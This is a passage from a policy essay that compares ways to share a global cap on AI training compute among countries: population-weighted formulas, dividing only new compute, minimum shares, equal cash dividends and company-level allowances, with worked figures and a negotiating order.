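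People who share the risks of AI training have a claim to protection, but that doesn't entitle them to train AI themselves. Neighbors of a chemical plant can demand inspections, insurance and a say in whether it operates, but they have no resulting right to build their own plants. Shared risk therefore supports a vote on the size of the cap and payment from those who train. Tradable entitlements would provide the payment, and a country could protect itself further by leaving its share unused. However, the rule as it stands gives nobody a vote on the cap.

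## Testing softer versions of the rule

The United States would lose 94% of its training rights under strict equal division, so it would be very unlikely to ratify the rule. Negotiators could soften the rule in four ways: base shares on both population and existing holdings, divide only new compute, guarantee every country a minimum, or share money and leave the compute where it is. The examples below again assume a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, with total compute capped at that amount, except where the total grows.

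### Mixing population with current holdings

The simplest compromise is a weighted average:

sᵢ = w × (pᵢ / P) + (1 − w) × (hᵢ / H)

Here sᵢ is a country's share of the cap and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The rule is strict equal division at w = 1, and every country keeps its present share at w = 0. Kulionis and colleagues list equality and sovereignty among the principles researchers have used to divide environmental limits. The weighted average combines the two, since sovereignty in climate policy usually means respecting existing use.

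At w = 0.5, the United States gets about 38% of the compute, the average of its 4.2% share of world population and its 72% share of the existing stock. China gets 13.5%, India about 9% and sub-Saharan Africa about 8%. When the cap equals the existing stock, every gain or loss is w times what it would be under strict division, so the United States loses 6.78 million H100-equivalents instead of 13.56 million.

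The United States would keep more than half of the world's compute until w passed about one third, and would stay ahead of China until w reached 0.83. Negotiators could raise w over time, as the "contraction and convergence" proposal would have done for carbon emissions. If w started at zero and rose by 0.05 a year, the American share would fall below half in the seventh year, and China would overtake the United States in the seventeenth.

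The United States would want a low weight, while India and the African states would want a high one. China would prefer a high weight too, partly because a low one makes it more vulnerable to a tight cap. At w = 0.5, China would lose compute under any cap below 14.8 million, compared with 11.8 million under strict division. The European Union would get between 5% and 7% at w = 0.5, close to its share under either extreme, so it has little at stake in the choice of w and might be a good broker.

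The formula's main drawback is that it rewards countries for building before the treaty takes effect. If governments announced a future date for measuring holdings, then at w = 0.5, each extra million H100-equivalents that China installed before that date would raise its entitlement by about 430,000. The same million would raise the US entitlement by only about 130,000, because the United States already has most of the stock.

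A date in the past would remove this incentive, but it would make the treaty depend on disputed estimates. China had between 7% and 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so its share at w = 0.5 could be from 12% to 15.5%. American negotiators would also have to decide whether to count smuggled chips. If they counted them, China would get an entitlement of 330,000 chips for hardware it obtained in breach of American law, based on the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips.

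### Dividing only new compute

A treaty could instead let every country keep the compute it has and divide only what the world adds later. In the strictest version, the United States gets no additional compute until its share has fallen to 4.2%, and the other countries divide all the growth by population. The American share is then 72% divided by G, the number of times the world total has multiplied. It reaches 4.2% when G is about 17. If the total multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is:

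t = ln(72 / 4.2) ÷ ln(g)

The wait is 2.4 years at 3.3-fold growth and 3.1 years at 2.5-fold growth. The higher rate is Epoch AI's average for total capacity since 2022, which includes an exceptional 2023. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lower rate is the better guide because total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured, and its growth will settle at 2.5-fold a year if additions keep growing at that rate. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

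The future rate depends on the number of chips and the performance of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems also grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each both rose 1.6-fold a year. If chips kept improving at that pace but their number stopped growing, the wait would be about six years.

These waits also depend on the rest of the world being able to take over all the building. Countries outside the United States have 5.6 million H100-equivalents. For the world total to keep growing 2.5-fold a year without American additions, they would need 35.6 million after one year, more than six times what they have now. If their own stock grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the American share would take about 4.4 years to fall to 4.2%.

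Owners of existing American data centers would prefer this version to the mixed formula, because they could keep everything they had bought. Chipmakers could also keep selling. American cloud companies would probably build abroad, using the allowances of countries such as India, so the industry's location would spread faster than its ownership. The American government would like this version much less, since the country's share would fall to 29% after one year of 2.5-fold growth.

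The main drawback is for safety, because a government that wanted a cap to slow AI down would first have to accept 17 times as much compute.

### Why a flat cap defeats it

If the total stays at 20 million, nobody can add compute until somebody retires some. Suppose chips last five years, the stock contains equal amounts of every age, and American owners may not replace what they retire. The wait is then:

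t = L × (1 − 4.2 / 72)

If the service life L is five years, the wait is 4.7 years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a likely range of three to six years for L, which would make the wait 2.8 to 5.7 years.

The actual stock of chips is much younger than this example assumes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's compute even if no chip ever wore out. If chips lasted five years and the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, only about 3% of it would retire in the first year.

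| American share of world compute | Total grows 2.5-fold a year | Flat cap, chips of all ages | Flat cap, mostly new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls below 50% | 0.4 years | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Falls to 36%, half its present level | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Falls to 4.2% | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 4.9 years |

Because the stock is young, the total wait is only slightly longer, but most of the change comes in the last 18 months. India would get almost nothing from the treaty for more than three years, and an American government could change its mind in that time.

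Normally, old chips lose importance because new ones outnumber them. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative compute around four years after introduction. A flat cap would stop this dilution and give American owners a reason to keep old chips running as long as possible, since they could not replace them. If they kept them in service for nine years, as Google did with its P100s, the wait would be at least eight and a half years.

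A treaty could solve this by making rights to existing compute expire on a fixed schedule, even if the chips still worked. A schedule that moved a fifth of the way to equal shares each year would be the same as the mixed formula with w rising by 0.2 a year. It would also leave owners with working chips they could no longer use, which dividing only new compute was supposed to avoid.

### A minimum for every country

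Another approach gives each of n countries the same minimum share, m, and divides the rest by current use:

sᵢ = m + (1 − n × m) × (hᵢ / H)

The International Monetary Fund allocates votes in a similar way. It divides about 5.5% of the votes equally among its members and assigns the rest mainly according to their financial quotas.

A minimum of 0.1% for each of the 193 United Nations members would take up 19.3% of the cap. The United States would get 0.1% plus 80.7% of its present 72% share, or about 58%. Each country would have at least 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two 10²⁶ FLOP training runs a year. Four countries would have to pool their minimums for a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

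Small states would like this version best. A minimum share of 0.1% would give any country with fewer than 8.3 million people more compute than equal division per person. Nearly half of the UN's members are that small. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get two H100-equivalents per resident. American negotiators might like this version too, because it could win many votes with a small concession.

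The main drawback of this version is its effect on large poor countries. Whatever the size of the minimum, a country gains only if it now has less than 1/193 of the world's compute, or about 0.5%. India gains the most under strict equal division, but it may now have up to 1.5%, in which case it would lose compute under this version. China would certainly lose, as its share would fall from 10% to 8.2%, so it would probably refuse.

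Negotiators could fix this by making each country's minimum proportional to its population and dividing the rest of the cap by current use, which is the same as the mixed formula with a low weight on population. If they set aside the same 19.3% of the cap for these minimums, the United States would keep 59% and India would get at least 3.4%.

### Equal cash in place of compute

The fourth change leaves compute to the market. An international body auctions all the permits, and every person in the world receives an equal part of the revenue:

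payment per person = q × C / P

Here q is the price of a permit for one H100-equivalent for a year. If q were $10,000, the auction would raise $200 billion and pay each person about $24. The same amount of money would flow between countries as if every government leased out its whole surplus, but it would go to residents instead of governments.

Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system in case AI breaks the link between work and income and concentrates wealth. Plan A's dividend is global but far from equal. According to Benzinga, it starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032, while adults outside the US and China get an average of $1,200. Dividing the same money equally among about 270 million American adults and 4 billion adults in those other countries would give each person roughly $4,000. That would more than triple the payment abroad but cut the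 American one by over 90%.

The companies that own the chips would prefer a cash version of the rule to any version that moves compute, if they could afford the permits. Residents of countries with corrupt governments would also have reason to prefer cash, and the climate surveys suggest that equal transfers can win majority support even in rich countries. Governments that want their own AI industry would object to the cash version.

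Their objection points to the main drawback, which is that cash does not spread control. In the model used by Growiec and colleagues, a dividend funded by permits makes incomes more equal but leaves ownership of compute and robots as concentrated as before. Of the policies they compare, only giving people stakes in the capital would change who owns it. India would also have no share to take back later, unlike a country that leases out its entitlement.

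### Free allowances for efficient companies

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal allocates permits to companies rather than countries. It covers only inference, because they fear that a blanket cap that included training would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Their scheme therefore doesn't limit training, which is the purpose of equal division.

Each company receives free allowances, measured in units of power:

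Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Oᵢ is the company's output, the operations it performs for customers. B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that the regulator normally sets at 1. A company that uses half the benchmark power per operation needs half of its allowances and can sell the rest.

Bornstein and Bedi hope that such sales will support start-ups and academics. But allowances depend on output, so a company with a hundredth of OpenAI's output would receive about a hundredth as many allowances, regardless of its engineers' skill. An academic laboratory without customers would get none. The scheme also excludes companies below a certain size, so the smallest would have no allowances to sell.

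Large companies have a further advantage because efficiency depends heavily on the age of the chips. Nvidia's GB200s need about 59% as much power as H100s for the same computation. If the regulator based the benchmark on GB200s, a company with H100s would have to buy the other 41% of its allowances from companies that could afford newer hardware. Epoch AI puts the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's compute at 71%, which is a reasonable first guess at their share of the allowances. Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, would probably be net buyers.

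Bornstein and Bedi reject giving every company the same allowance. They argue it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a much smaller firm. A defender of equal division per person could accept that argument for companies but not for countries, since a country's population already measures how many people it has to serve.

Their mathematical model has a useful implication for all the versions above. It assumes that a company weighs better performance against cost, and it gives the number of operations the company chooses as:

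x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Here a is the cost of an operation, b is the permit price per operation, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. If k is 1 and permits double the cost of an operation, computation falls by 29%. The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula, so a company that receives more of them sells more or buys fewer but does the same amount of computing.

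If countries trade entitlements freely, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 reduces what the United States pays to keep its chips running from about $136 billion a year to about $68 billion, at $10,000 per entitlement, but the chips stay in the same places. The formula affects where compute is located only if governments restrict trading or keep part of their entitlement for their own use.

### An order for negotiators

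The table compares each country's share before any trading. The rows for new compute show shares one year after the treaty begins, when the total has grown 2.5-fold unless the cap is flat. The last row assumes that inference follows the location of chips and ignores differences in efficiency.

| Version | United States | China | India | European Union | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
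| Present holdings | 72% | 10% | 0–1.5% | 5–9% | 0–1% |
| Strict equal division | 4.2% | 17% | 17.8% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Mixed formula, w = 0.5 | 38% | 13.5% | 9–10% | 5–7% | 8–8.5% |
| New compute only, United States frozen | 29% | 15% | 11–12% | 5–7% | 10% |
| New compute only, by mixed formula, w = 0.5 | 52% | 12% | 5–6% | 5–8% | 5–5.5% |
| New compute only, flat cap, United States frozen | 70% | 10% | 0.3–1.8% | 5–9% | 0.3–1.3% |
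| Minimum of 0.1% per country | 58% | 8% | 0.1–1.3% | 7–10% | 5–6% |
| Equal cash: share of compute | 72% | 10% | 0–1.5% | 5–9% | 0–1% |
| Equal cash: share of the money | 4.2% | 17% | 17.8% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Bornstein and Bedi's allowances | about 72% | about 10% | 0–1.5% | 5–9% | 0–1% |

Someone seeking agreement should probably begin by applying the mixed formula to new compute only. With w = 0.5, American companies would keep all their chips and could add 11.4 million H100-equivalents in the first year, and the United States would still have a slight majority of the world's compute. China's allowance would triple to about 6 million, but China could fill it only if the United States let it buy most of the additional chips, because Huawei cannot make nearly enough.

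If governments insisted on a flat cap for safety, the next proposal would be to apply the mixed formula to the whole stock of compute, with a population weight that started low and rose on a published schedule. India and the African states would get little compute in the early years, but equal cash payments could give them a reason to sign. The payments would not be enough for China, which is unlikely to accept a permanent seven-to-one American lead in return for about $10 a person.

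A small minimum share for every country would be worth adding if the treaty needed broad support at the United Nations. Splitting 5.5% of compute equally, the proportion the IMF uses, would give each country about 5,700 H100-equivalents. The United States would keep 68% if the rest were divided according to current use. Bornstein and Bedi's formula could later help each government divide its national allocation among its companies, though a regulator would have to adapt it to training.

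Strict equal division would come last. India or a group of African states might still open the talks by demanding it, to have something to concede.
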